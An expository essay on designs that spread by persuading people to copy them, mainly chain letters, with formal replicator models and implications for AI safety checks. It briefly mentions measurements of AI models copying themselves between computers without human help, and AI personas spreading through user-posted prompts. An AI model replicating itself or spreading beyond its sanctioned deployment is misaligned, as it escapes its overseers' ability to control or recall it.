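# Designs that spread by getting people to copy them, and how safety checks can account for this

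## What does it mean for a design to spread through people?

Whether a sheet of paper that says only "copy me and send me on" spreads depends on its surroundings. In an empty room, it stays a single sheet until it rots. In an office with a photocopier and people who find the sentence funny, lucky or faintly threatening, the same sheet may become ten by the end of the week and a few hundred by the end of the month.

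Chain letters, recipes and popular computer programs all spread this way. They can't copy themselves, so people make the copies, usually on purpose and often gladly. This matters for AI safety because AI systems now produce many sorts of designs, and anyone who checks a design for danger has to know whether one copy will lead to more. A check that covers only physics, or only computer networks, correctly predicts whether a design will multiply in an empty room, but it may be wrong about an office, where people could copy the design.

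A *design* is anything specified well enough that someone or something can make it again, such as a text, a program, a machine, or a character that an AI model plays. A *replicator* is a design whose existing copies cause further copies. If a reader photocopies a newspaper article for friends, who photocopy it in turn, the article has started to replicate. Printing a hundred thousand copies of the newspaper's front page isn't replication in this sense, because the press makes every copy and none of them leads to another.

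The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the notion, defined it more loosely as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which would include the front page. He also distinguished active replicators, which influence their own chance of being copied, from passive ones, which do not. This distinction, summarised in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), comes closer to the narrower sense. The sheet of paper is active because its one sentence is a *copying instruction*, a request or command, within a design, to copy that design. *The Power of the Meme Meme* recounts how the writer Douglas Hofstadter and his readers collected examples in the 1980s, ranging from a bare "Copy me!" to versions with a curse or three wishes added, and then to full chain letters.

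Everything outside the design that its copying relies on is its *replication environment*. For the sheet this means paper, toner, electricity, people who read English, and at least one person willing to press the button. Biology is no different on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that no biologist ever thought a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start copying itself, because genes replicate only with the help of complicated molecular machinery. (Whether the sheet then "copies itself" in any strict sense is a separate matter, with formal measures of its own.)

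A "copy" of an AI model can mean a stored file or a running program. The file can sit on a thousand disks while nobody runs it. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model or of a *persona*, a stable character that a model adopts in conversation.

### Who does the copying

Some designs copy themselves. A bacterial cell, for example, takes in energy and raw materials and uses its own machinery to make another cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls such things simple reproducers and contrasts them with scaffolded reproducers such as viruses, which something else has to reproduce. The engineered simple reproducer that people have feared most is a swarm of microscopic robots that could turn plants and animals into more robots. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* describes this scenario, better known as "gray goo".

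Other designs use machines without their owners' consent. *Viruses of the Mind* (Dawkins, 1991) gives the example of the Internet Worm of November 1988, a program that got out of control and clogged the memories of around 6,000 computers within 24 hours. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured AI models copying themselves between computers without human help. Anthropic did the same that year, in tests reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Such tests do not measure copying by persuasion.

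Some designs spread because people choose to copy them. Dawkins mentions destructive programs called Trojan horses, which cannot replicate themselves and rely on people to pass them around for their pornographic or otherwise appealing content. Useful programs spread the same way, because people try them and recommend them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that as a graduate student at Berkeley he began sending software he had written to others with similar small computers. It grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and so many people wanted it that he never finished his PhD. The essay is a famous warning about technologies that replicate themselves, and Joy did not count his own software among them. He was right by his definition, since Unix could not copy itself, but it still multiplied because people copied it.

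Some cases are harder to classify than these examples suggest. People carried floppy disks by hand in 1990 without knowing there was a virus on them, so this belongs with copying without consent. A Trojan horse is harder to place because the user chooses to copy the program but is misled about what it does. It seems best to count this as choice, since the design still spreads by appealing to people, and to treat the deception as a separate wrong. One program can also fall into more than one group. Dawkins recalls a hobbyists' magazine that printed the text of a computer virus for its readers' interest. The virus could spread from a disk without anyone's agreement, but it could spread from the magazine only if a reader chose to type it in. The classification therefore applies to a design together with a route, and a checker who blocks one route has learned little about the others.

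People can act as a copying medium because they have, to some degree, the two qualities that Dawkins says any parasitic replicator needs from its surroundings: a readiness to copy information accurately and a readiness to obey instructions contained in it. Cells and computers excel at both. Human brains copy less accurately (he guesses about as well as an RNA virus), and people obey instructions only some of the time. A photocopier or a "forward" button largely fixes the inaccuracy, but people's inconsistent obedience still makes human copying much harder to predict than machine copying.

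### Why check for multiplication at all

Suppose an AI system produces plans for a cheap water heater, and somebody has to decide whether to release them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing high-stakes decisions about AI systems and their outputs on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The world model need not be complete, but it has to contain whatever bears on the harm in question.

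Suppose the checker proves that one heater can do at most $10,000 of damage. That may be enough if there is only one heater. For N heaters, the proof bounds the total damage at N × $10,000, so if nobody knows N, it gives no bound on the total.

A small risk per copy also adds up as the number of copies grows. If each heater has a one-in-a-million chance of burning down a house, a single heater is about as safe as anything in the home. With a million heaters that fail independently, the chance that at least one burns down a house is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for time. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The checker sets n in that calculation by deciding how long the guarantee has to last, whereas the number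 of heaters depends on how many people like the design enough to copy it.

Multiplying the harm from one copy by the number of copies gives only a rough estimate of the total. Ten copies of a chain letter annoy one household less than ten times as much as the first did. In other cases the total grows faster than the number of copies, as when a million heaters switch on at six in the evening and overload the grid. Spreading is not harmful in itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites the Heifer Project, a charity that gives farm animals to poor households, as a safe self-replicating "technology" that does good by multiplying. A large number of copies is a reason to recheck a bound on harm that was worked out for one copy, but it is not enough to reject the design.

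Joy made the underlying point about robots: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". Copying also takes away the usual remedy, a recall. A manufacturer knows roughly how many heaters left the factory and can recall them, but nobody has a list of the heaters that people built in their garages from a downloaded plan. Air and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AI agents that spread on their own, because stopping the spread means disabling every copy.

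The number can also rise very fast in theory. *Why Won't This Inspirational Email Chain Letter Leave Me Alone*, an article in Nautilus, describes an email that asks each recipient to forward it to 20 people within five days. If everyone complies, 20 people get it on the first day, another 400 by the fifth and another 8,000 by the tenth. The eighth round, on day 35, would need 25.6 billion new recipients, but the article estimates that about 3 billion people were online at the time. Real chain emails don't spread like this, so most recipients must be dropping out, although the email claimed that people seldom do. The calculation gives the maximum spread, and how far a design falls short of it depends on what people decide to do.

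### What a limit on mass and energy misses

An obvious safeguard is to limit the material and energy a design may use, for example by requiring that no AI-generated design weigh more than one kilogram or use more than one kilowatt-hour. This is sensible for many dangers, since a small object with little energy can usually do only a little damage. The rule even restrains some replicators. If a machine had to build its copies out of its own one-kilogram allowance, and each copy weighed five grams, it could make at most 200.

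The chain letter escapes a weight limit because the people who pass it on supply the paper. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, studied 33 versions of one letter, nearly all photocopies, which they had collected between 1980 and 1995. The average length was about 2,000 characters, which fits on one sheet of office paper. That sheet weighs about five grams, far below a one-kilogram limit. Yet Bennett and colleagues think some version of the letter has probably reached millions of people, and a million single-sheet copies weigh five tonnes.

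They also supplied their time. If a million recipients each spend five minutes reading and copying the letter, the total is about 83,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work. That total can't be worked out from the letter's weight. Email widens the gap between the size of the message and the time it takes up, because 2,000 characters of plain text occupy only about two kilobytes. A million copies fit into two gigabytes, less than the storage of a cheap phone, but each recipient still spends five minutes.

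The total across all the copies would be the right quantity to limit, but to calculate it the checker needs N, the number of copies. N depends on how many people will want a copy, which can't be worked out from the physics of the sheet. A low total limit would also forbid hymn sheets and school textbooks, which use far more paper than any chain letter and which most people are happy to have around.

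The plan for a physical machine is a text, just as a letter is, so a limit on mass doesn't stop it from spreading. The plan for the water heater has negligible mass, and whoever builds the heater buys the steel. The limit restricts the mass of each finished heater but not the number of heaters people build.

### The surroundings a check assumes

Any claim that a design cannot multiply depends on its surroundings, even when they are not stated. The surroundings assumed in a safety check are called the *reference environment*. The sheet of paper cannot multiply if the reference environment is the empty room, but it can if it is the office.

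Nanotechnology researchers faced this problem early. The Foresight Institute drew up guidelines for the field after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. A June 2000 draft ruled out artificial replicators capable of replicating in a "natural, uncontrolled environment", which is an explicit reference environment. That wording covers a device that might escape into a forest, but it is much less clear whether it covers a device that people enjoy owning, in a town full of willing owners with workshops.

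The same doubt applies to the technical safeguards. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a "vitamin architecture", in which a replicator depends on a material it must get from outside, and a "broadcast architecture", in which it is controlled from outside. The book argues that together they remove almost any possibility of replication beyond a very controlled and artificial setting. This protection looks strong against an escaped machine but is weaker against a popular one, because people can supply the vitamin, just as printer owners buy ink.

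Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this in principle. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, and they expect that in many cases this will include human behaviour. They also concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, whether a letter spreads depends on facts about its readers. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the predictive models that AI systems use for planning, adds that accurate prediction does not by itself show such a model to be safe, since errors elsewhere can lead to unsafe decisions. A model could track every atom of the sheet in the empty room and still mislead a checker assessing what would happen in the office. Including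 people in a safety proof is hard, and there are several competing proposals for how to do it.

### Four families

Evidence on copying by choice comes mainly from four families of designs. Chain letters are the simplest. Their instruction to copy is explicit, and in photocopied letters, at least, small errors show who copied from whom. Another family is commercial products whose users recruit new users. A payment app, for example, may reward a customer for each friend they persuade to sign up.

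Open-source code is software whose authors let anyone copy and change it. It shows how far a design can spread just by being useful, since it usually contains no request to copy it and developers take it because it saves them effort. Some then develop their copy separately, which makes it a *fork*.

AI personas are the newest and least understood family. A user who has grown attached to one may post a text meant to reproduce the same character in other people's AI conversations. The text can be as short as a chain letter, but a persona, unlike a chain letter, can talk to readers, answer their doubts, and help write the next version.

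## Does a chain letter copy itself, or do people copy it?

A chain letter contributes one page of text to its own copying, and its replication environment supplies the rest. This is *assisted reproduction*, copying in which something other than the design performs or enables at least one step. Researchers have argued for decades about whether assisted reproduction counts as replication, although most of them were considering machines rather than letters. If it doesn't count, people merely copy the letter, as they copy tax forms.

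### Surroundings that do all the work

The argument began with cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a limited number of states, that all update together by a rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbours. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern, on a grid with 29 possible states per cell, that builds a copy of itself. His pattern was enormously complex, but under some rules even a single cell can multiply. Arthur Burks, who completed and published von Neumann's work after his death, gave an example that is quoted in the slides *von Neumann and Complexity*. If a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, a single lit cell reproduces "trivially" into the cells around it, and soon the whole grid is lit. The copying comes from the rule, since the cell only has to be on. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová,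 2025) makes the same point with red dye, which spreads throughout water although nobody would call it a self-replicating organism.

Burks wanted to exclude such cases by requiring some minimal complexity. A self-reproducing pattern also had to be a Turing machine, which means roughly that it could carry out any computation. This requirement correctly excludes the lit cell. But Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, objected to a closely related requirement, that the pattern be able to build anything from a description. That requirement also excludes every living thing, since nobody has shown that a natural reproducer can do this, and the first self-replicating molecules very probably couldn't.

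Computing power also doesn't guarantee replication. Cotler and colleagues built a cellular automaton in which patterns can perform any computation but none can replicate. Each computing unit marks the cells it visits and halts as soon as it enters another unit's territory, so the units never pass information to each other.

Under Langton's own test for self-reproduction, the parent must be mainly responsible for building its offspring. It need not be wholly responsible, since molecules rely on physics too. As a practical sign of this, he looked at whether the parent's stored information is used both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy without interpreting. A living cell uses its DNA in both ways, and so does the small loop of signals that Langton designed with its instructions. Each time the instructions go round, the loop builds one side and one corner of a new loop, finishing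 after four rounds.

The chain letter passes half of this test. A reader follows the words "make five copies" as an instruction, and the photocopier then reproduces them as black marks without interpreting them. But the reader and the photocopier do all of this, so the letter can hardly be mainly responsible for its own copying. It seems to belong somewhere between a lit cell and a living cell, which suggests that replication comes in degrees.

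### With the letter and without it

Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, treat self-replicability as a number that describes a thing and its surroundings together, rather than as a yes-or-no property. They argue that every pattern relies on rules it did not make, so reliance on the surroundings can't separate trivial replicators from real ones. Snowshoe hares, for example, replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and hardly at all in deep space, so it means little to say that they replicate well in general.

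To get the number, imagine two histories that start out almost identical, except that one contains the thing and the other doesn't, and compare how much of it each contains later. This takes four definitions:

- A *context*, E, is the complete state of the surroundings at one moment, including any copies already there.
- The *time development function*, T(E, t), gives the state that E turns into after time t.
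- A *dissimilarity measure*, with a tolerance ε, settles how different two things may be and still count as the same. For a chain letter it might forgive spelling mistakes but not a new story.
- The *presence*, P(E, S), is the probability that a randomly chosen part of E matches the thing S within that tolerance. In simple cases it is the number of copies divided by the number of parts.

For a context E₁ that contains S and a context E₂ that doesn't, the score over a given period is

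R = log [ ∫ P(T(E₁, t), S) dt ÷ ∫ P(T(E₂, t), S) dt ]

where both integrals run over that period. E₂ must differ from E₁ as little as possible, so that the comparison picks up the effect of S and nothing else. *Overall self-replicability* is the limit of this score as the period grows without end. If S makes no difference to how much of S there will be, the score is zero. A positive score means that S leads to more of itself, and a negative score means that it leads to less.

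In one example, S is a run of three filled cells on a ring of seven. Over a 14-step cycle, the run appears 13 times in one history and 7 times in the other, so the score is log(13/7), or about 0.62. On a ring of five cells, no pattern scores above zero.

Now put a chain letter in an office, and compare it with the same office after the company has moved out. In the staffed office, suppose that every copy leads to one new copy a week and that nobody throws any away. In both cases a stranger pushes one more copy through the letterbox at the start of week 6, whether or not the first letter is there. (Without some such copy, the bottom integral is zero.) If one letter existing for one week counts as one copy-week, the first ten weeks give these totals:

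| | Copy-weeks with the first letter | Copy-weeks without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty office | 15 | 5 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Staffed office | 1,054 | 31 | log 34 ≈ 3.53 |

The readers raise the letter's score a good deal, as they should. But the letter scores 1.10 even in the empty office, where nobody copies anything, because a sheet lying on the floor counts as present every week. Any durable object would score well for the same reason. A measure of spread should count only new copies, which the letter on the floor doesn't cause.

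Letting the period run for ever makes the problem worse. Suppose the staffed office stops at 500 copies, when everyone willing has joined in. It reaches that number in week 10 with the first letter and in week 15 without it, and from then on the two histories contain the same number of copies. Those five weeks matter less as the period gets longer, so the score falls towards zero. The empty office, meanwhile, has two sheets instead of one for ever, so its score settles at log 2, about 0.69. Overall self-replicability therefore ranks the empty office above the staffed one. For chain letters it is much better to fix a period in advance.

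The score also depends on the stranger's copy. If nobody else would ever have written this letter, the bottom integral is zero for both offices, and Adams and Lipson leave such a score undefined in one passage and call it infinite in another. Their model of a growing crystal illustrates less extreme cases. Planting a crystal scores log(1 − 1/log(1 − c)), where c is the probability per unit of time that one starts by itself. The score is 2.35 when c is 0.1, but only 0.13 when c is 0.999 and a crystal was about to form anyway. A letter can thus score high because it is unlikely to arise by itself. Adams and Lipson accept this because complex things are unlikely to arise by chance, but it makes the score a poor guide to how far a letter will travel.

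Their more general measure, *relative replicability*, suits the chain letter better because it applies the same formula to any two states of the same surroundings. We can put the letter in both offices, leave out the stranger, and compare the offices directly. Over ten weeks, the staffed office has 1,023 copy-weeks and the empty one has 10. The natural log of that ratio, 102.3, is about 4.6, which measures only what the readers add.

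None of these scores depends on who does the copying. Adams and Lipson mention robots made of cubes that build copies of themselves from more cubes, and their measure gives the same score whether the cubes come from a large stockpile or a person keeps putting them in place. That is enough for counting copies, but someone who wants to prevent them also needs to know which steps depend on people.

### What each step needs

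Webster and Malcolm (2012), in *R-Models*, offer a way to write this down. An R-model, short for reproduction model, consists of:

- a set of states, and the actions that lead from one state to another
- a set of entities, with a record of which entities are present in which states
- a path of actions along which one chosen entity, the reproducer, reproduces
- a function, Aff, that assigns to each action the entities without which it cannot happen.

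The name Aff comes from "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings make possible for an animal, as a cave affords shelter to a mouse. Webster and Malcolm's first example is a virus that infects bacteria. Both the virus and the host cell are needed for the virus to attach, and the host is needed for every later step, up to the release of new viruses.

A small R-model of a photocopied chain letter has four actions:

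| Action | State before | State after | Entities needed (Aff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Letter unread | Letter read | letter, reader |
| Decide | Letter read | Reader willing | reader |
| Copy | Reader willing | Copies on the desk | letter, reader, photocopier |
| Send | Copies on the desk | A copy with someone new | letter, reader, post |

Webster and Malcolm call the set of all entities that the path needs its *ecology*. A model is *assisted* if its ecology contains anything besides the reproducer, and *trivial* if its ecology does not contain the reproducer. Here the ecology is the letter, the reader, the photocopier and the post. The model is assisted because its ecology includes more than the letter, but it isn't trivial because the letter must be present for someone to read it.

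Now take the reader away. By definition an action can occur only in a state that contains everything in its Aff set, and all four sets contain the reader. In a room with a letter, a photocopier and a postbox but no reader, none of the four actions can occur, so no path leads from one letter to two. Taking away the photocopier does less, because a patient reader can copy a page by hand. (Strictly, the definition only requires the reproducer to be present at both ends of the path, so a letter that just lies there also "reproduces". To avoid this, the final state has to contain an extra copy.)

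The conclusion depends on the list of actions being complete. If the letter arrives by email and a program forwards every message automatically, the list must include an action that needs a letter and a mail server but no reader. A model that omits this action will wrongly rule out copying without a reader.

### Moving the boundary

So the letter needs help, but Webster and Malcolm prove that whether a reproducer needs help depends on the choice of model. Every R-model has a related model of the same process in which the reproducer is unassisted, and every non-trivial R-model has a related one in which it is assisted. The models are related by refinement. Model N *refines* model M if the states, actions and entities of M have counterparts in N such that possible steps remain possible, entities that were present remain present, and each action's counterpart needs whatever the action needed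 in M. The reproducer and the starting state must also correspond.

We can remove the outside help by treating the letter, the reader, the photocopier and the post as a single reproducer, the letter system. The states and actions stay the same, but every action now needs only the letter system. Mapping each of the four old entities to the letter system gives the required refinement.

To introduce help, we add a new entity G that is present exactly where the reproducer is, and assign to G everything the reproducer did. Webster and Malcolm suggest thinking of G as something very basic, such as the laws of physics, or the grid for Langton's loop. For example, one can always attribute a bacterium's reproduction to chemistry, even though the bacterium seems to reproduce alone. Mapping G back to the reproducer recovers the original model. The new model is assisted as long as the reproducer did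 at least one thing that G can take over, which is why this half of the theorem covers only non-trivial models.

Whether a chain letter copies itself depends on what we count as part of the letter. Whether it has help depends on how we model the process, not on the process itself. Webster and Malcolm's earlier *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* has the same dependence. It sorts reproducers by whether they supply their own description and their own copying mechanism. If the model treats only the file store as external, a certain computer virus supplies its own mechanism. If the model treats the whole operating system as external, the same virus supplies neither a description nor a mechanism, which puts it in the same class as a photocopied page.

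The boundary matters because the models don't contain the same facts. In the merged model, the letter system counts as present wherever any of its parts is, so it is present in a room with a letter and no reader. The four actions still can't occur there, but a checker can no longer tell why from the list of needed entities. A checker who works from that list would miss the most useful fact about chain letters, that they can't spread without readers.

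Webster and Malcolm draw a similar lesson for antivirus software. If a scanner can intercept a virus's calls to the file store, the model should treat the virus and the file store as separate entities. If the scanner can't intercept the virus's calls to the operating system, the model should treat those two as one. By the same reasoning, a model used to decide whether to warn a chain letter's readers, slow them down or change their minds should treat the readers as separate from the letter.

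One argument holds that nothing copies itself unaided. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen observed in 1959 that if a reproducer is a mathematical function that outputs itself, defining the function requires first specifying its possible outputs, which include the function itself. Webster and Malcolm note that this circularity disappears if something in the surroundings produces the copy. Adams and Lipson prefer to avoid it by accepting offspring that only resemble the parent and treating a thing now and its copy later as distinct. If Rosen was right, it is normal for a reproducer to depend on others, although the chain letter does so to an unusual degree.

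### Does a hammer replicate?

If people count as part of a replicator's environment, almost anything people make copies of could qualify as a replicator. Hammers, wheat fields and recordings of hit songs are common because people want them. If each of these is a replicator, the word means little more than "popular", and a safety check that flags replicators will flag nearly everything worth having.

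But a design replicates only if its existing copies cause new ones, and many popular things don't meet that condition. If a hammer is removed from a toolbox, the factory, which works from drawings and orders, will make as many hammers as before, or one more if the owner needs a replacement. So an existing hammer can reduce the number of new ones. It can also cause a copy, if a neighbour borrows it, likes it and buys another. Both effects are probably small, so hammers are weak replicators at most.

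Wheat is a clearer case, because next year's wheat grows from this year's grain, and no farmer can grow it without grain. It seems right to say that wheat replicates with human help, since a few sacks of a new variety can become a whole region's crop. A hit song is a more mixed case. Some people play it because they heard a friend play it, while others hear it because a record company paid to promote it. A song that owes its whole audience to promotion is more like a newspaper's front page than a chain letter.

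*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises a related distinction that Dawkins made between germ-line and dead-end replicators. Germ-line replicators are potential ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, while dead-end replicators, such as the genes in most of the body's cells, can be copied only a limited number of times. Because the distinction depends on potential, a gene in a sperm that never fertilises an egg is still germ-line. Much the same is true of a chain letter that the recipient throws straight in the bin. A safety check that takes place before anybody has copied anything also has to assess potential.

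Nobody can apply the causal test just by inspecting the design, because it requires an estimate of what people would have done if the existing copies had not been there. Checking whether the design carries a copying instruction would be easier, since anyone can do that by reading it. Webster and Malcolm, like Dawkins, separate active from passive reproducers, but their criterion is whether the design does anything to obtain the machinery that copies it. By that criterion, an ordinary photocopied page is passive, a virus that injects its genes into a bacterium is active, and a letter that asks for copies is arguably active too.

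A design can spread without an instruction to copy it, and the instruction doesn't guarantee that people will. Open-source code spreads without any such request, while a page that says only "copy me" can hang on a noticeboard for years and be ignored. Finding out what makes a request succeed would require studying readers. It may be more useful to ask whether each copy gives people what they need to make the next one. A letter does, so any recipient can copy it. Someone who wants to copy a hammer has to measure it first, and someone who wants to copy a water heater has to take it apart, but the plan for the heater is as easy to copy as a letter.

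Engineers tend to ask how much of the copying a design does itself. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, defines the *degree of self-replication* as the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of the parts it starts from. If the parts vary a lot, he uses the most complex one. A robot that clips together a few ready-made modules, each with its own motor and microprocessor, has a low degree because a factory has already made the complex parts. Chirikjian estimates that physical replicators to date score in the tens or hundreds, and suggests that a bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, might score in the millions. He regards this as a difference in degree, not in type. He also concedes that the score depends on whether complexity is measured by the number of parts, the energy needed to make them, or the length of the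 program that controls their assembly.

The formula gives a chain letter a strangely high score. If each printed character counts as a part, a letter of 2,000 characters scores 2,000, well above the robots, although the letter assembles none of its characters. The ratio measures how hard the assembly is, on the assumption that the system does it. The definition used by Chirikjian and colleagues avoids this problem. As Adams and Lipson report it, a system is "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an external agent controls any part of the process.

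*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* deals with dependence more directly, listing parasiticity as one of 137 design properties. It measures parasiticity on a continuum or by the number of "vitamin processes", meaning processes the replicator can't perform internally. Almost every process involved in copying a chain letter is a vitamin process. The book also quotes US patent rules, which separate bacteria from viruses much as Godfrey-Smith does, calling self-replication direct in bacteria and indirect in viruses.

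As the book points out, a replicator that depends heavily on one kind of surroundings fails when they change. An English chain letter is harmless in an office where nobody reads English. In the right office, dependence is an advantage, because a page that leaves all the work to others takes only a few seconds to copy. A safety check that flagged only self-sufficient designs would pass the chain letter but stop a clumsy robot that needs a week and a crate of rare parts to build another.

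For safety purposes, then, causation is the best of these dividing lines, even though it includes wheat and some hammers. Causation is also a matter of degree, which can be expressed as the number of new copies each existing copy causes. For most hammers, that number is close to zero.

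## What in a message makes people pass it on?

In October 1974 the American Folklife Center at the Library of Congress collected a typed page with instructions to make 20 copies within 95 hours and a promise of good luck in return. The page included several short stories to support the promise. In these stories, Constantine Dies had his secretary make 20 copies and won $2 million in a lottery a few days later. Carlos Brandt lost the letter and then his job, but got a better job after he found the letter and sent it to 20 people. General Walsh received $775,000, failed to pass the letter on, and died six days after it reached him. Zorin Barrachilli threw his copy away and died nine days later.

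*Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) reprints this page among many others. VanArsdale, a mathematician, began collecting chain letters in 1973 and has put more than 900 dated ones online, so anyone can see when each part of the formula appeared and which letters later died out. He mostly has to guess why a particular phrase worked, and often says so.

Hofstadter's chapter on "viral sentences" in *Metamagical Themas* uses fishing terms for the main ingredients of such messages. The *bait* is the incentive to take up a message, and the *hook* is the copying instruction, which urges people to spread it. A bare "Copy me!" has a hook but no bait, while the 1974 letter surrounds its hook with a great deal of bait. *Bait breakdown* (2011), a blog post about the chapter, adds that bait must catch and hold a reader's attention before any offer can work.

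### The parts of a luck letter

The promise of a reward is very old. Scientific American's *Share This* cites an ancient Egyptian text that offered readers a place on the boat of the god Ra if they copied a picture. In Europe, "Letters from Heaven", supposedly written by God, offered protection from swords and cannon. By 1922 the main American letters promised only good luck. This promise is easier to believe and more likely to come true, since something pleasant happens to most people within nine days. A reader who notices it may feel obliged to copy the letter.

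A threat can give even a sceptic a reason to copy. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in a million that the curse is real and would pay $10 million to stay alive. Avoiding the curse is then worth $10 to them, more than the $2 that twenty stamps cost in 1974. This reasoning is poor, because copying the letter might just as well bring bad luck, but only the risk of not copying appears in the letter. VanArsdale noticed that death in these stories comes mostly to people who destroy the letter or throw it away, while people who are merely late tend to lose money or a job. This suits a letter that depends on copying, since a late reader can still make copies.

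Testimonials, the stories about earlier recipients, became common around 1930. VanArsdale sorts them into five plots, each of which suits a reader in a different situation:

| Plot | Example | Reader it may persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Win | General Patton received $1,600 after getting the letter (1952) | Someone who has just had good luck |
| Comply, then win | Franklin Roosevelt won a third term 52 hours after mailing the letter (1949) | Someone waiting for a lottery draw |
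| Lose | Mr Nevin broke the chain and lost everything (1939) | Someone who can't afford bad luck now, such as a parent with a son at war |
| Win, then lose | Dr Anderson won $25,000 but lost it because he broke the chain (1944) | Someone who has had good luck but made no copies |
| Lose, then win | Carlos Brandt lost his job, sent the copies and got a better one (1974) | Someone who missed the deadline and then had bad luck |

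A letter with several of these plots can fit almost anything that happens to the reader next. Some of the stories may be true. VanArsdale estimates that 250 million English-speaking adults each threw away about six luck letters in disbelief over 25 years, or 1.5 billion letters. The chance that an American dies on any given day is about 0.000024. Even if the letters have no effect, roughly 36,000 people should have died exactly nine days after throwing one away.

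A higher quota gets more copies from each reader who complies, but it puts other readers off. A letter that appeared in 1959 asked for 20 copies instead of the five that earlier letters had requested, and it also introduced the story of the dead general. The larger quota produces more letters as long as it drives away fewer than three-quarters of the people who would have made five copies. VanArsdale has found no letter that threatens people for making too few copies. The letters threaten bad luck for those who make none, and he thinks this vagueness helps, because a reader who would never make 20 copies may still make three.

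A deadline stops people from setting the letter aside and forgetting it. It also helps the letter reach readers before competing letters do, which matters because few people will copy two luck letters in a row. On one letter from 1979 and 1980, 72 recipients wrote down the date. The average gap between dates was seven days, about what one would expect from a 96-hour deadline plus three days in the post, so the people who copied the letter seem to have done so roughly on time. A strict deadline would give late readers an excuse to give up, but Carlos Brandt's story shows them that they can still put things right.

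People sometimes pass on a message for reasons that aren't in its text. Around 1990, an old-fashioned luck letter that asked for five copies and made no death threat circulated among journalists, executives and film people. Each sender added a cover letter on company stationery and included copies of the earlier cover letters. VanArsdale's five examples contain between 17 and 48 cover letters each. Some senders joked that they were afraid of bad luck, but he thinks their main motive was to show whom they knew. Someone who checked only the wording of the luck letter would have missed this.

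### Improvement without a designer

In 1979 a new ending appeared on letters of the 1974 type: "Do not send money. Please do not ignore this. It works." None of the earlier letters in VanArsdale's archive has this ending, but all 160 of his luck letters of this type from 1980 to 2005 do, counting a few that seem to have lost some of the words in copying. Within a few years, the descendants of one letter had replaced all competing letters.

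The new letter could replace the old one with an advantage too small for anyone to notice. Suppose 100 letters usually lead to another 100 a week later, and a new phrase persuades one more reader in every hundred to make 20 copies. Then 100 letters with the phrase lead to 120, and their number doubles in about 27 days. Meanwhile the older letters lose readers, because people who have just copied one luck letter tend to throw the next one away.

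Identifying which words gave the advantage is much harder. The same 1979 letter also promised luck only "provided you in turn send it back out", where the promise had previously been unconditional. VanArsdale finds it nearly impossible to judge whether this condition or the new ending did more to spread the letter. When the letter moved to the Internet, the ending soon disappeared and the condition stayed, which is some evidence that the condition mattered more. He calls features that spread only because they appear beside a successful one *riders*. By 1983, for example, copying errors had turned the name Zorin Barrachilli into Dalan Fairchild. The surname then appeared on nearly every letter, probably because it was on a letter that succeeded for other reasons and people could still read it on a bad photocopy.

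According to VanArsdale, people made most of the successful changes deliberately, but often without foreseeing why they would succeed. A letter from 1939 already contained the words "Do not send money". A craze for letters that asked for dimes had flooded the post in 1935, and many people were throwing away anything that looked similar. VanArsdale thinks the command helped because it showed at a glance that this letter was different. Whoever added it may only have wanted to stop people from sending money.

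A few improvements probably began as mistakes. Around 1910 someone miscopied "starting" as "stating" in the instruction about when to begin, and readers responded by writing down the date. VanArsdale suspects the date reminded the next reader that time was running out. He also thinks the quota of 24 copies on some letters began as a deadline of 24 hours. Selection works the same way whether changes are deliberate or accidental, because it requires only that people copy some versions more often than others.

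### A family tree from file sizes

A family tree of the letters could show whether a phrase succeeded once, on a single lucky letter, or several times in separate lines. Several independent successes would be much better evidence that the phrase helps. Bennett and colleagues tried to build such a tree from their 33 letters. They think people photocopied each letter until it was barely legible, then somebody retyped it and introduced new mistakes. The office worker who loses his job has 23 different names in their collection, including "Carlo Craduit".

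A standard method for comparing genes, which lines up matching passages, gave poor results. It couldn't handle two letters in which someone had rearranged the sentences, and it grouped three short letters together merely because short letters have less room to differ. Bennett and colleagues turned to file compression instead. A compression program saves space by removing repetition, so two similar letters take up less room when the program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. If C(A) and C(B) are the compressed sizes of two letters, and C(AB) is the size of both compressed together, their relatedness is

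[C(A) + C(B) − C(AB)] ÷ C(AB)

Suppose each letter compresses to 800 bytes on its own. Compressed together, two letters with nothing in common take 1,600 bytes and score 0, two identical letters take about 800 bytes and score 1, and a pair that takes 1,000 bytes scores 0.6. A second program turned the scores for all the pairs into a tree. Bennett and colleagues chose the root themselves, near one of the oldest letters.

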